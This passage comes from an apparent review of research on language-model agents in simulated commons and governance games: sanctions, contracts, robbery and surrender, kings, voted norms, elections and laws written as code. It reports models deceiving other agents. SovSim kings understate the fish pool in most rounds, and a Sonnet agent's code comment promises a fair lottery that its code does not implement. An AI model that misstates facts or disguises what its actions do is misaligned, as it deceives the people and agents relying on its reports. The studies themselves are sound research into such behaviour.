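The sanctioning group's effect is less clear among the ordinary models. GPT-4o-mini chose to stay outside the group 41 per cent of the time and always contributed more than 5 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.8 tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the effect of a punishment from three tokens to one, and 18.5 when they tripled the price of imposing one, though they ran each version only once. An agent deterred by punishment should respond to the size of the penalty. These agents would probably have contributed anyway, in which case the sanctions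 fail the third condition for an institution, that the rule change behaviour. The models that the researchers treat as failures offer better evidence of such a change.

In the same checks, o1-mini continued to free-ride. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 increased the return on each contribution, but its average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. Renaming the groups "Independent" and "Accountable" and calling the game a community project reduced its free-riding from 69 to 46 per cent, again in a single run.

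In every version, the agents could choose whether to join the sanctioning group, but the researchers had written its rules and set its prices. Even under those conditions, punishment does not reliably help. In one set of experiments from 2026, it lowered contributions in four of nine comparable models.

Dante's *Behavior in Silico* rebuilds Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's 1992 experiment with language-model agents and reports that they reproduced its central results. A reconstruction takes its fines from the original, so the experimenter supplied the institution. The results are also open to contamination, because the 1992 paper is among the best-known works on the commons and a model's training data may well include its findings. Dante's second chapter varies the bargaining rules, property rights, prompts and model families. This is a sensible way to test for contamination, since an agent repeating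 a memorized result should be slow to respond when the rules change.

### Contracts and mediators

Peer punishment requires an agent willing to pay to fine another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four mechanisms that do not rely on this. Repetition lets the same players meet again and respond to what happened before. Reputation shows each player a new partner's past behaviour. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose full plan they know in advance. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

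A contract can remove the incentive to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and leaves its partner with 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that cooperator 2. A lone defector then ends up with 1 and its partner with 2, so each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

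A mediator can achieve the same outcome without transferring money. It might promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for any player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then earns 2 if the other also delegates, and never earns less than by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games. Without any mechanism, all six defected throughout, so the divide between reasoning and ordinary models did not appear. The games are single-shot and the agents are instructed to pursue selfish goals, which makes defection much less surprising than in a fifteen-round game with no stated aim. Contracts and mediation restored cooperation best. Repeating the game worked far less well once the partners varied.

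Cooperation also became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the better-earning models spread. Willis and colleagues had found the reverse in large anonymous groups. The mechanisms probably explain the difference, because they make cooperation the profitable choice, so it spreads when successful models are copied. The researchers supplied all four mechanisms, and the agents could only decide how to use them. The program also carried out the payments and the mediator's plan, so the agents never had to work out who would enforce the deal.

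### Robbery and surrender in *Artificial Leviathan*

Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in a war of all against all, and would escape it by giving up their freedom to a sovereign who kept the peace. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that escape with nine agents running GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

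Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats one unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, trade, donate or rob. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that tries to rob another names the land or food it wants, and the victim either resists or concedes.

If the victim resists, the program decides the fight. With σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the chance that A beats B is:

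P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

Agents' strengths vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two sides in a fight have nearly even chances. An agent that is 0.4 stronger than its opponent wins about 60 per cent of the time.

If the victim concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. The superior may take any of the subordinate's land or food, and the subordinate may not refuse or act against the superior. In return, the superior should protect the subordinate from outsiders. If a superior concedes to another agent, all its subordinates also come under that agent's authority. Dai and colleagues call each concession a social contract and say that a commonwealth exists once all the agents answer, directly or through others, to one sovereign.

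A sovereign appeared in all four baseline runs, in one of them on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions before the commonwealth formed to 4 per cent afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent, and trade from 13 to 23 per cent.

The rules of surrender leave little room for any outcome other than a single leader. The simulation begins with nine independent agents, and each surrender reduces the number of independent leaders by one. No action can increase it, because a subordinate can never leave and a defeated leader brings its followers along. After eight surrenders, one leader remains. The agents' choices affect how long this takes and whether it happens before the run ends, but two equal camps, a council or a defensive alliance could at most be a stage on the way.

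The prompts also account for much of the war. They describe the agents as self-centred and free of ethical restraint, and suggest robbing as a way to get food in the beginning. On an average day, 10 units of land yield 5 units of food and an agent needs only 1, although Dai and colleagues describe the setting as one of scarcity. An agent that only farmed would fall short about one day in ten, and its savings would usually cover the shortfall.

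An agent deciding whether to surrender to a robber is instructed that it wouldn't want to concede to someone it has never lost to, and that conceding makes sense only after many defeats. An agent that remembers only one day cannot know that it has lost many times, so it is not surprising that such agents took more than 90 days on average to form a commonwealth, and that agents with longer memories formed one sooner.

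The peace that follows also comes partly from the definition of a subordinate. Subordinates may not resist their superior, so once everyone has the same superior, resisted robberies almost have to disappear. They fell from 31 per cent of actions to 1 per cent. According to the prompts, the superior will punish outsiders who rob its subordinates, but punishment isn't one of the four actions. The superior could presumably rob the outsider in return.

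Each agent decided when to stop fighting and join the commonwealth, and this was not automatic. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely words, the agents only robbed and resisted, and the commonwealth formed late or never. The researchers supplied the institution itself, so no agent proposed a sovereign or could have written a different contract.

### A king who can empty the pool

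In *Artificial Leviathan*, a sovereign's rule is peaceful largely because the simulation forbids resistance. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* examines how a ruler uses a resource when nobody can stop the ruler. Its simulation, SovSim, adapts a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in which 280 people played in groups of four.

Four players share $120 and take money from it in multiples of $3. Each earns a third of what they take plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking $3 therefore earns a player $1 but costs every player, including the taker, 75 cents. On net, the taker gains 25 cents and the group loses $2.

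In the symmetric version, all four choose at once and may each take up to $30. In the second version, a boss with the same limit chooses after seeing what the other three have taken. In the third, a king also chooses last but may take everything that remains. SovSim repeats the game for up to twelve rounds, and what remains doubles after each round, as in GovSim. The pool holds at most $120 and collapses if less than $12 remains. A fourth version, new to SovSim, lets the king tell the others the size of the pool, which they cannot check.

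The human kings took $18.16 on average from the common pool. Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran a version in which the money began as four private endowments of $30 and the players decided how much to contribute. The payoffs were the same, but the kings in this version took only 63 cents on average. People with unlimited power evidently treated money that others had chosen to give differently from money that had belonged to everyone from the start.

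SovSim uses only the common-pool versions. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. The same model filled every role in a run.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's average take, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $25.80 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $12.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $60.00 |
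| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28.80 |

Across the eleven models in the study, the survival rate was 35 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 73 per cent lower with a king and 87 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash had kings who sustained the pool in every run.

GPT-4o-mini shows most clearly that an agent's role affects how much it takes. As one of four equals it never took more than its sustainable share, and in a separate test it picked a sustainable amount every time. As king it took 96 per cent of whatever the others left. In one trace it decides to take $72 of the remaining $78 to maximise its payoff. That earned it $25.50 for the round, only $6 more than if it had taken nothing and let the pool refill to $120, and it destroyed the resource. An inability to work out the sustainable limit doesn't explain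 this case, although Piatti and colleagues gave that explanation for most of GovSim's failures.

The paper attributes the collapses mainly to the dominant agent, and across the models, greedier leaders were associated with earlier collapses. But the subordinates often changed their behaviour as well. GPT-4o-mini's workers took more than their sustainable share in 59 per cent of their decisions when a boss would choose after them, and o4-mini's peasants did so every time under a king. The subordinates may have been taking what they could before someone else did, although o4-mini had managed only two successful runs even when its agents were equals.

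To check whether a model told it is a king simply acts like the kings in stories, the paper calls the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still took 98 per cent of the remainder and emptied the pool, and GPT-4o still kept the pool going through all twelve rounds. The payoffs and the order of play are enough to produce both results, at least in these two models.

Kings who could lie about the size of the pool usually did. Across six models, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, most often understating it so that the peasants would take less. GPT-4o's kings lied in every round, by $17 on average. The pool survived in three of their five runs, compared with all five when the king could not lie.

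The experimenter supplied the whole institution in SovSim. The peasants never agreed to have a king, and they cannot talk, punish him or remove him. He makes no laws either. (Rehm also tried a dictator at the lake, where the agents write laws.) SovSim therefore tests how agents use power and live under it, but it cannot show whether they would create or accept such a ruler.

GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in the first round, close to the human kings' $18.16, but the comparison overstates the model's generosity. The human kings played only once, so whatever they left in the pool mostly benefited the others. GPT-4o's kings had eleven more rounds to come, so they had good reason to let the pool recover. In the published run, they took little until the twelfth round, when nothing they left could grow back, and then they took a large share.

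## Voting on norms and electing leaders

The peasants in SovSim had no say in who ruled them. Two other research groups let agents vote every round, one on the rule the group should follow and the other on who should lead it. The program did not enforce the result in either case. An agent that ignored the vote could fish as much as it liked and risked at most a penalty from another agent.

### Ten villagers who don't know the payoffs

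Gupta and colleagues simulate ten villagers who fish from a shared lake. Each has to eat a fixed amount of fish a day and dies if its savings run out. Unlike the agents in GovSim, the villagers aren't told how fast the fish multiply. They have to infer how much fishing the lake can sustain from how hard the others fished and how much each has saved. The researchers withhold the payoffs partly because a model may have learned in training how to cooperate in standard games, where every action has a known reward. This should reduce contamination, though a model could still recognise a story about villagers and an overfished lake.

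Every round has four steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Each villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1.
2. It may name one villager to punish.
3. It revises its own view of how to fish and proposes a policy for the community.
4. It votes for one of the proposed policies.

The winning policy goes into every agent's prompt for the next round, and each agent judges for itself whether it is complying. If the policy is to fish moderately, for example, each agent decides what counts as moderate. Proposing and voting take two model calls per agent each round, far fewer than a group conversation, so the method can handle larger groups.

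The catch and the regrowth follow standard equations from fisheries economics. With R for the stock, eᵢ for villager i's effort and α for fishing efficiency, villager i catches:

hᵢ = α × eᵢ × R

The same effort therefore brings in fewer fish as the lake empties. If R⁺ is the stock left after everyone has fished, K the lake's capacity and r the growth rate, the next round starts with:

next R = R⁺ + r × R⁺ × (1 − R⁺ / K)

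The capacity is 300 fish. The growth rate is 0.6 in the rich environment and 0.2 in the scarce one, which gives the following regrowth:

| Fish left after the harvest | New fish, rich | New fish, scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| 150 | 45 | 15 |
| 270 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The fish stock doesn't grow when the lake is full. The group can sustain the largest catch by leaving the lake half full each round, which yields 4.5 fish per villager in the rich environment and 1.5 in the scarce one. Villagers who fish too little can starve even when the lake is full. A run ends when the stock falls below a minimum or the first villager starves, so a short run doesn't always mean that the villagers overfished.

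### Rule-based villagers and the median

Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues ran the simulation with their rule-based agents, which cap each villager's catch at the median of everyone's proposals.

Suppose five villagers propose caps of 4, 5, 6, 9 and 30. The median is 6 and the mean is 10.8. If the greediest villager raises its proposal from 30 to 300, the mean jumps to 64.8 but the median stays at 6, so the villager gains nothing by exaggerating. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why a majority would also settle on the middle number. If each villager prefers the cap closest to its own proposal, 6 beats both 5 and 9 by three votes to two.

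The language-model agents vote on proposed norms because the proposals are sentences, which, unlike numbers, have no midpoint to adopt as a compromise. Ten villagers can propose ten different sentences, so if the one with the most votes wins, two votes could be enough.

The researchers used the rule-based runs to check that the simulated fishery behaves as research on people would predict. When they switched punishment off at round 15, the villagers depleted the lake faster. Altruistic groups, which started with low effort and low caps, lasted longest in the scarce environment. In the rich environment, they sometimes starved from fishing too little, and mixed groups did best. These agents also directly copy one another's effort and proposed caps, and are more likely to copy villagers who have done better.

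Two details weaken the check on punishment. The published parameters set the punisher's cost at zero, which removes the dilemma over who will bear it. Gupta and colleagues also say their altruists punish more than the selfish agents, but the parameters give altruists at most a 10 per cent chance of punishing and selfish agents a 40 to 50 per cent chance. In any case, the programmers wrote these agents' responses to punishment, so the results are not evidence about language models.

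### What the language models did

Gupta and colleagues then tested seven language models in both environments. They made a villager altruistic or selfish with a single starting sentence, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed, and they ran each combination ten times, for up to 50 rounds each time.

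In the scarce environment, groups running Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when their starting sentence was altruistic. Groups running smaller models collapsed early with either starting sentence. In the rich environment, the smaller models often lasted longer with a selfish start, because altruistic villagers sometimes starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically stopped at about round 30. Those two had settled on smaller catches than the lake could sustain, so some of their runs may have ended with a villager starving while fish were still plentiful.

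The choice of model mattered much more than the starting attitude. In the rich environment, it accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, compared with 2 per cent for the mix of altruists and selfish villagers. The norms also clustered by developer, with similar norms from OpenAI's two models and from Meta's two Llama models. A shared prior would produce this pattern, and the villagers seem to have had much of the norm before they learned anything at the lake.

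To find out what kept the groups going, the researchers removed parts of the simulation for three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. One version removed the agents' ability to see how their peers were doing, which is how they learn from each other. Another removed their common norm, and a third removed both.

| What the villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
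| Peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Peers' results and a voted norm | about 23 |
| A voted norm only | 27.1 |

Gupta and colleagues do not state the figure for the full version, but it follows from their overall average of 21 rounds if all four versions had the same number of runs. They conclude that groups need some form of coordination, either by imitation or by a common norm, since groups with neither collapsed soonest. Their averages support the narrower conclusion that seeing peers' results added little by itself, and that groups with a voted norm lasted longer when they could not see those results. The researchers suggest that villagers imitate whoever is doing well in the short term, which in a selfish group means whoever is overfishing. Groups that started selfish and had only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds.

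The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With a voted norm but no elected leader, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average group with neither, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

These results are better evidence for an institution than GovSim's spoken quotas. All the villagers receive the norm, it carries over to the next round, and removing it shortens survival for at least two models. But Gupta and colleagues did not test broadcasting a randomly chosen proposal, so it is unclear whether voting mattered or whether sharing any proposal would have worked as well. They also do not report how often the language-model villagers punished anyone, so one cannot tell whether the villagers followed the norm because they expected punishment or because the norm contained a useful number.

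The published examples suggest that the number mattered. At the start, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o proposed that everybody fish at full effort, claiming this would keep the lake healthy. DeepSeek-R1 had lowered its proposed effort to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o moved to 0.9, then 0.8, and reached 0.6 only in round 30. The villagers had learned from the lake's condition that their first rule was wrong and replaced it with a better one.

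DeepSeek-R1's villagers proposed more elaborate institutions in later rounds. By round 40 they suggested that everyone pay a share of their savings into a common pool according to ability, and by round 50 they suggested fixed penalties and priority support for villagers 0 and 5. These proposals amount to a welfare system with a progressive tax, but the villagers could not carry them out because the simulation has no action for giving fish or money to anyone.

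### Electing a leader in AgentElect

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentElect, a version of GovSim with elections, to compare groups with no leader, a fixed leader and an elected leader. For up to six months, eight agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. The stock doubles every month in GovSim, but in AgentElect it grows by a random factor between 1 and 3. In a month of low growth the lake may barely recover, so the agents can no longer safely catch half the stock and split it equally.

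In the elected groups, four of the eight agents are permanent candidates and the other four vote. Each candidate has an assigned social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much a person values their own outcome relative to other people's. Psychologists express it as an angle. Someone at 0 degrees cares only about their own outcome, someone at 45 degrees cares equally about both, and someone at 90 degrees cares only about the others. A negative angle means wanting others to do worse. Faulkner and colleagues use four types:

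- An altruistic candidate will sacrifice its own catch for the others.
- A prosocial candidate wants everyone to do well, itself included.
- An individualistic candidate cares only about its own catch.
- A competitive candidate wants to catch more than the others.

A balanced slate has one candidate of each type. A second slate replaces the competitive candidate with another prosocial one, and a third replaces the altruist with another individualist.

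Each month the candidates write agendas, and each voter reads them and chooses one candidate. Whoever gets the most votes leads for the month, with ties broken at random. All eight agents then see the winning agenda and privately decide how much to fish. The leader receives the true catches, writes a report and opens a discussion. The prompts include a request to be honest in half of the runs and permission to conceal or manipulate information in the other half.

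The experimenters supplied the idea of an enforced quota by prompting candidates to include principles, a way to allocate fishing quotas and an approach to enforcement in their agendas. The candidates filled in the details. One altruist proposed 5 tons each, with smaller future quotas or community service for anyone who took more. Such proposals are not binding, because the simulation has no community service and even the leader cannot limit another agent's catch. In one discussion, the leader asked Jack, an individualist, to explain why he had taken 10 tons. He replied that he would keep doing what was best for himself while the rules were so loose, and added, "I want to see real structure, not just appeals to fairness."

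The losing candidates can also talk the leader out of the agenda. In another run, an altruistic leader called Julia proposes 4.1 tons each. Jack, who took 20 tons the month before, asks for 6, and four others support him. Julia offers 5 and then 5.5, and the group accepts. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents mentioned one another or invited one another to speak. They found no significant difference between competitive and prosocial candidates on the balanced slates, although the competitive ones often got no votes.

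Some of these discussions contain less deliberation than their length suggests. In one, a voter called Luke proposes a committee to set up a community fund and volunteers to join it. The next three speakers repeat his message almost word for word, each volunteering for the same committee. The agents have no action for creating or using such a fund, just as they have none for DeepSeek-R1's common pool.

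### The election or the plan?

Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 per cent longer. Compared with groups with fixed leaders, they caught 16.7 per cent more and survived 35.5 per cent longer. The figures come from 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some in which 20 GPT-4.1 agents shared the lake.

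In the runs with eight honest GPT-4o agents, leaderless groups caught 118 tons in total and lasted 1.9 months, while elected-leader groups caught 179 tons and lasted 4.5 months. The leaderless baseline is low compared with the original GovSim fishery, where five GPT-4o agents without a leader lasted the full year in every run. With three more fishermen and unpredictable regrowth, no leaderless GPT-4o group reached month six. Part of the gain from electing leaders therefore comes from making the problem hard enough for leaderless groups to fail.

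The headline percentages also depend heavily on how one averages. The study has eight combinations of model, group size and honesty prompt. Giving each the same weight produces these results:

| Group | Total catch (tons) | Months survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 120 | 3.0 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 141 | 2.6 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 170 | 5.3 |
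| Fixed prosocial leader | 188 | 5.5 |
| Elected leader | 172 | 4.7 |

On these averages, electing a leader raises the catch by 43 per cent and survival by 58 per cent, compared with having none. Averaging the percentage gains in survival for each combination instead gives about 122 per cent. Much of that comes from the groups of 20, which, without a leader, always emptied the lake in the first month, so even a few extra months count as a gain of several hundred per cent.

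With Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaderless groups survived for more than five months on average. Elected leaders hardly changed survival time, but with honest agents they raised the total catch from 114 to 213 tons. The leaderless groups had been fishing too little, and leaders seem to have used quotas to tell them how much more they could take.

The fixed leaders provide the best evidence on whether the election itself matters, because they also announce an agenda every month but aren't elected. In all eight combinations, groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived longer on average than groups with elected leaders, and in seven of the eight they caught more. Groups evidently don't need to choose their leader to benefit from having one.

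Elections can keep bad leaders out. Fixed competitive leaders took between 23 and 65 tons a month for themselves on average, and their groups rarely survived the first month. Elected leaders beat the fixed-leader average because two of the four types of fixed leader were selfish, and voters nearly always avoided selfish candidates. On the balanced slates, almost all the votes went to the prosocial and altruistic candidates.

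These elections were not a demanding test of the voters' judgement, because the selfish candidates made little effort to hide their aims. One individualist's agenda included a plan to "divide and conquer" the other fishermen. A competitive candidate with permission to deceive still wrote that its main concern was its own income. Candidates in human elections are seldom this open, and it is not yet known how these models would vote if a selfish candidate copied a prosocial one's agenda.

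The comparison with a fixed prosocial leader is somewhat unfair to elections. The other seven agents in the fixed leader's group are ordinary fishermen, whereas an elected group includes one to three selfish candidates who keep fishing after they lose. With honest GPT-4o agents on the balanced slate, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a month and the prosocial one took 4.7. This difference also made elected groups less equal.

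No group in AgentElect had a plan but no leader. Other simulations suggest that such a group would do fairly well. A sentence stating the sustainable catch was enough to rescue several models in GovSim, and Gupta and colleagues' villagers lasted longer with a voted norm, although they had no leader. Most of the gain in AgentElect probably comes from a sensible catch figure that all eight agents read before they fish, and from a leader who keeps to it. A follow-up experiment could test this by giving a leaderless group the text of a winning agenda, and could measure what the vote adds by choosing the leader by lot from the same four candidates.

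Faulkner and colleagues leave the enforcement of group decisions to future work. In Rehm's lake simulation, a law that wins the vote is enforced because it becomes part of the program.

### Votes without consequences

*NomicLaw* is even further from enforcement because its winning rules never take effect. An agent that doesn't expect to live under a rule has little reason to worry about the rule's drawbacks, so its vote is weak evidence of which rules it would accept in practice.

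*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) simulates a political system with 17 agents. Ten are citizens and four are legislators from different parties. The others play a prime minister, the media and a mediator. Their prompts give them detailed personalities, including past traumas and private agendas. Over ten legislative sessions, they set an agenda, debate and vote while facing pressures such as a budget crisis. The researchers vary the electoral system, the charter and whether a mediator guides the debate.

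This design can compare constitutions given to the agents. If the same legislators behave better under one constitution than another, the constitution is a plausible cause. But the agents do not choose the constitution, so the simulation does not show what they would write themselves. Legislators' votes are also poor evidence of whether a law works. Showing that would require observing citizens change their behavior because of the law, such as fishermen catching less.

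*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* introduces De CivAI, a platform where agents with personalities, emotions and memories talk, propose policies and vote. The agents face a coming flood and must together build a dam, a public good that would protect them all. The researchers measure how agreeable the agents are and how strongly they favour building the dam, and report that democratic policy-making can significantly influence the agents' willingness to cooperate.

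An agent's willingness is easier to change than its conduct. In GovSim, Llama-3-70B could work out the sustainable catch but still emptied the lake in the first month, so a model's answer to a question can be a poor guide to its actions. An agent that has just helped pass a dam-building policy may well express support for dams because the policy and its own arguments for it are in its memory. A stronger test would give each agent limited labour or money, let it keep whatever it did not contribute, and compare the height of the dam with and without a vote.

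## Laws that agents write as code and vote into force

GovSim-SelfGovern is Rehm's version of the fishery from *Cooperate or Collapse*. Its agents cannot ignore a law that wins the vote, whereas the fishermen in AgentElect could ignore an elected leader's quota.

### From draft to running law

After the harvest and the discussion, each agent may write one law as a Python function, or amend or repeal an existing one. If a trial run shows that a law breaks one of the simulation's own rules, its author sees the error and has up to two attempts to fix it. The same model writes a one-sentence summary of the law for the ballot, which also lists whatever the trial changed. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal it.

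A law can limit catches, move fish between savings accounts and a common treasury, remove members or cap their number, and set how much of any excess catch the program confiscates.

The program rejects any law that creates or destroys fish, or that would leave the lake with no agents. It also rejects a catch limit too low for an agent to reach seven units, counting its savings. Five agents with no savings therefore cannot pass a limit that brings their total catch below 35 units, and can lower it further only by exiling an agent. The experimenter's rules thus steer a group that is short of fish towards exile.

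The same checks apply every time a law runs, and they can disable a law already in force. One group running Mistral Small 4 passed a law to top up the accounts of poor agents, but its code added fish to those accounts without taking them out of the treasury. The law got through its trial because no agent was poor at the time. The program later cancelled every payment under the law, so it could never help anyone.

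### Three lakes

Rehm tested the agents on three lakes, which all start full at 100 units. The abundant lake stays at that capacity. The other two shrink by up to 15 units a round, until the tight lake reaches 65 and the failing lake reaches 56. The totals in the table assume that the agents take half the lake's capacity every round.

| Lake | Final capacity | Final sustainable catch | Total over 12 rounds | Five agents need |
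|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 600 | 420 |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 420 | 420 |
| Failing | 56 | 28 | 379.5 | 420 |

The tight lake produces exactly as much in total as the five agents need. The first two rounds together produce a surplus of 22.5 units, and each of the last nine falls 2.5 units short, so all five agents can survive if they save the whole surplus.

On the failing lake, the same early surplus has to cover a shortfall of seven units a round, and the group ends up 40.5 units short. A better schedule, which also catches the fish that the shrinking lake can no longer hold, still leaves the group about 11 units short in the last round. The lake can sustain only four agents, so someone will starve unless the group finds fish elsewhere or loses a member.

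### Survival with and without laws

Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral five times each in every condition, for 40 runs per condition. The comparison groups played the same game and could talk, but could not pass laws. The main measure is the share of groups that reached round twelve without anyone starving. Removal by law doesn't count as starvation, so a group can succeed on this measure by exiling its members.

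| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Failing | 0.0% | 2.5% |

On the abundant lake, 30 groups with laws succeeded, compared with 21 without. Rehm paired each group that could pass laws with one that had the same model and random seed but no laws. In twelve pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

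The results for some models are more informative than the average across all models. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups always overfished, and their games lasted 2.6 rounds on average. With laws, four of the five groups survived without starvation. Successes rose from three out of five without laws to five out of five with them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each of the two Qwen models, but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4.

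GPT-5.4 Nano also improved, from four successes to five, but laws cannot be the reason, because its groups put only nine valid laws to a vote across all three lakes and passed none.

### What they proposed and what they passed

In the standard version of the game, the agents voted on 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. Rehm sorted them by what they did, counting any law that could remove a member as exile:

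| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with no victim named yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

A removal law seldom names anyone in its code. It might instead exile whoever is last in the list of agents or has too few fish. If its conditions are already true, the trial shows who would be exiled, and the ballot lists that agent as removed. If they aren't, the trial removes nobody, and voters can learn only from the summary that the law could remove someone.

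Agents proposed exile even when food was plentiful. Groups of five made 117 exile proposals on the abundant lake, which could have fed seven agents. The two GPT-5.4 models proposed no exiles on any lake, while Qwen 3.5 122B and Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than half of the proposals.

Rehm concludes that the groups on the failing lake died because they voted down laws that would have saved them. Voters may have been rejecting bad drafting, since 91 of the 118 exile proposals that named victims on that lake would have removed at least two members, when removing one early enough would have sufficed. But the 27 proposals that named only one victim did hardly any better. Only one of them passed, so Rehm's explanation probably accounts for much of the failure.

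Only one of the 91 larger removals passed. Its author was Luke, an agent running Sonnet 4.5, and the law applied whenever the stock fell below half the lake's capacity. With the capacity at 56, it set the number of members at:

max(1, (stock − 14) / 7, rounded down)

The law applies only when the stock is below 28, so this always comes to one. The law removed four of the five agents, including Luke. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favor came from agents it removed. Luke promised a fair lottery in a code comment, but the code gives priority to the agents who have been in the game for the shortest time. All five had been there equally long, so their order in the list decided who stayed. Sonnet's other population law did the opposite and removed the newest members first.

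Of the 40 groups with laws, only Luke's reached the end on the failing lake without starvation. This result shows that the measure can mean little.

Other laws were more like those of ordinary governments. Sonnet 4.5 groups passed a progressive tax and means-tested support for agents about to fall short. One group passed a law to conserve fish so that the group's population could grow, although no new agents can join the game.

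Agents often turned against their own exile laws after seeing the trial. On the failing lake, in the games without extended reasoning, they voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time if it would remove only others, and 19 per cent of the time if it would remove them. In the standard games, other voters supported a law 18 per cent of the time if it would spare them, and 6 per cent of the time if it would remove them.

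### Reasoning, a treasury and a dictator

Rehm made three separate changes to the game on the failing lake. In one version, the models could reason at length before proposing and voting. In another, the treasury began with 100 units, which the agents could use only by passing a law. In the third, one agent could enact laws without a vote.

| Version | Survived without starvation | Reached round 12 with anyone left | Average members left in those groups | Laws passed per run |
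|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard majority vote | 1 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Treasury of 100 units | 11 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Dictator | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced eleven successful groups, but in opposite ways. With reasoning, groups passed 62 per cent of all proposals, up from 24 per cent, and 47 of 156 exile laws, up from 5 of 147. All eleven of the successful reasoning groups removed members. In the public-goods games in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by contrast, the reasoning models mostly contributed less. The results may differ because an agent at this lake can work out that it will probably starve if the group does nothing.

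The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had passed no laws in the standard game, passed 29 of the 47 exile laws. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups did much worse, and their games lasted 2.8 rounds on average instead of 10.4.

The treasury's 100 units more than covered the shortfall, so exile was largely unnecessary, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. All five groups running Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded, as did three running Sonnet 4.5 and three running Mistral Large 3, but no groups running other models did. GPT-5.4 Nano never wrote a valid law, so its groups could not use the fish in the treasury.

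The dictator results suggest that the vote was not the only obstacle. All 32 of the dictators' exile laws took effect, yet only six groups succeeded, four of them running Qwen 3.5 122B. The improvement over majority voting could be chance (p = .062). Dictators running Haiku 4.5 or either GPT-5.4 model never wrote an exile law, so there was nothing for a vote to block. Rehm also points out that dictators passed fewer laws than majorities did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of less law-making. A dictator with extended reasoning would be a better test.

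The timing of removals may also matter. All seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round seven or later. Rehm is cautious about this result because groups that legislate early may already have been doing better.

### Removal now, or in a future crisis

In the live games, exile laws passed more often when the ballot named no victim. To test whether the ballot caused the difference, Rehm took a law that a Mistral Small 4 group had passed and had all eight models vote on edited versions of it, each posed as a single question outside any game.

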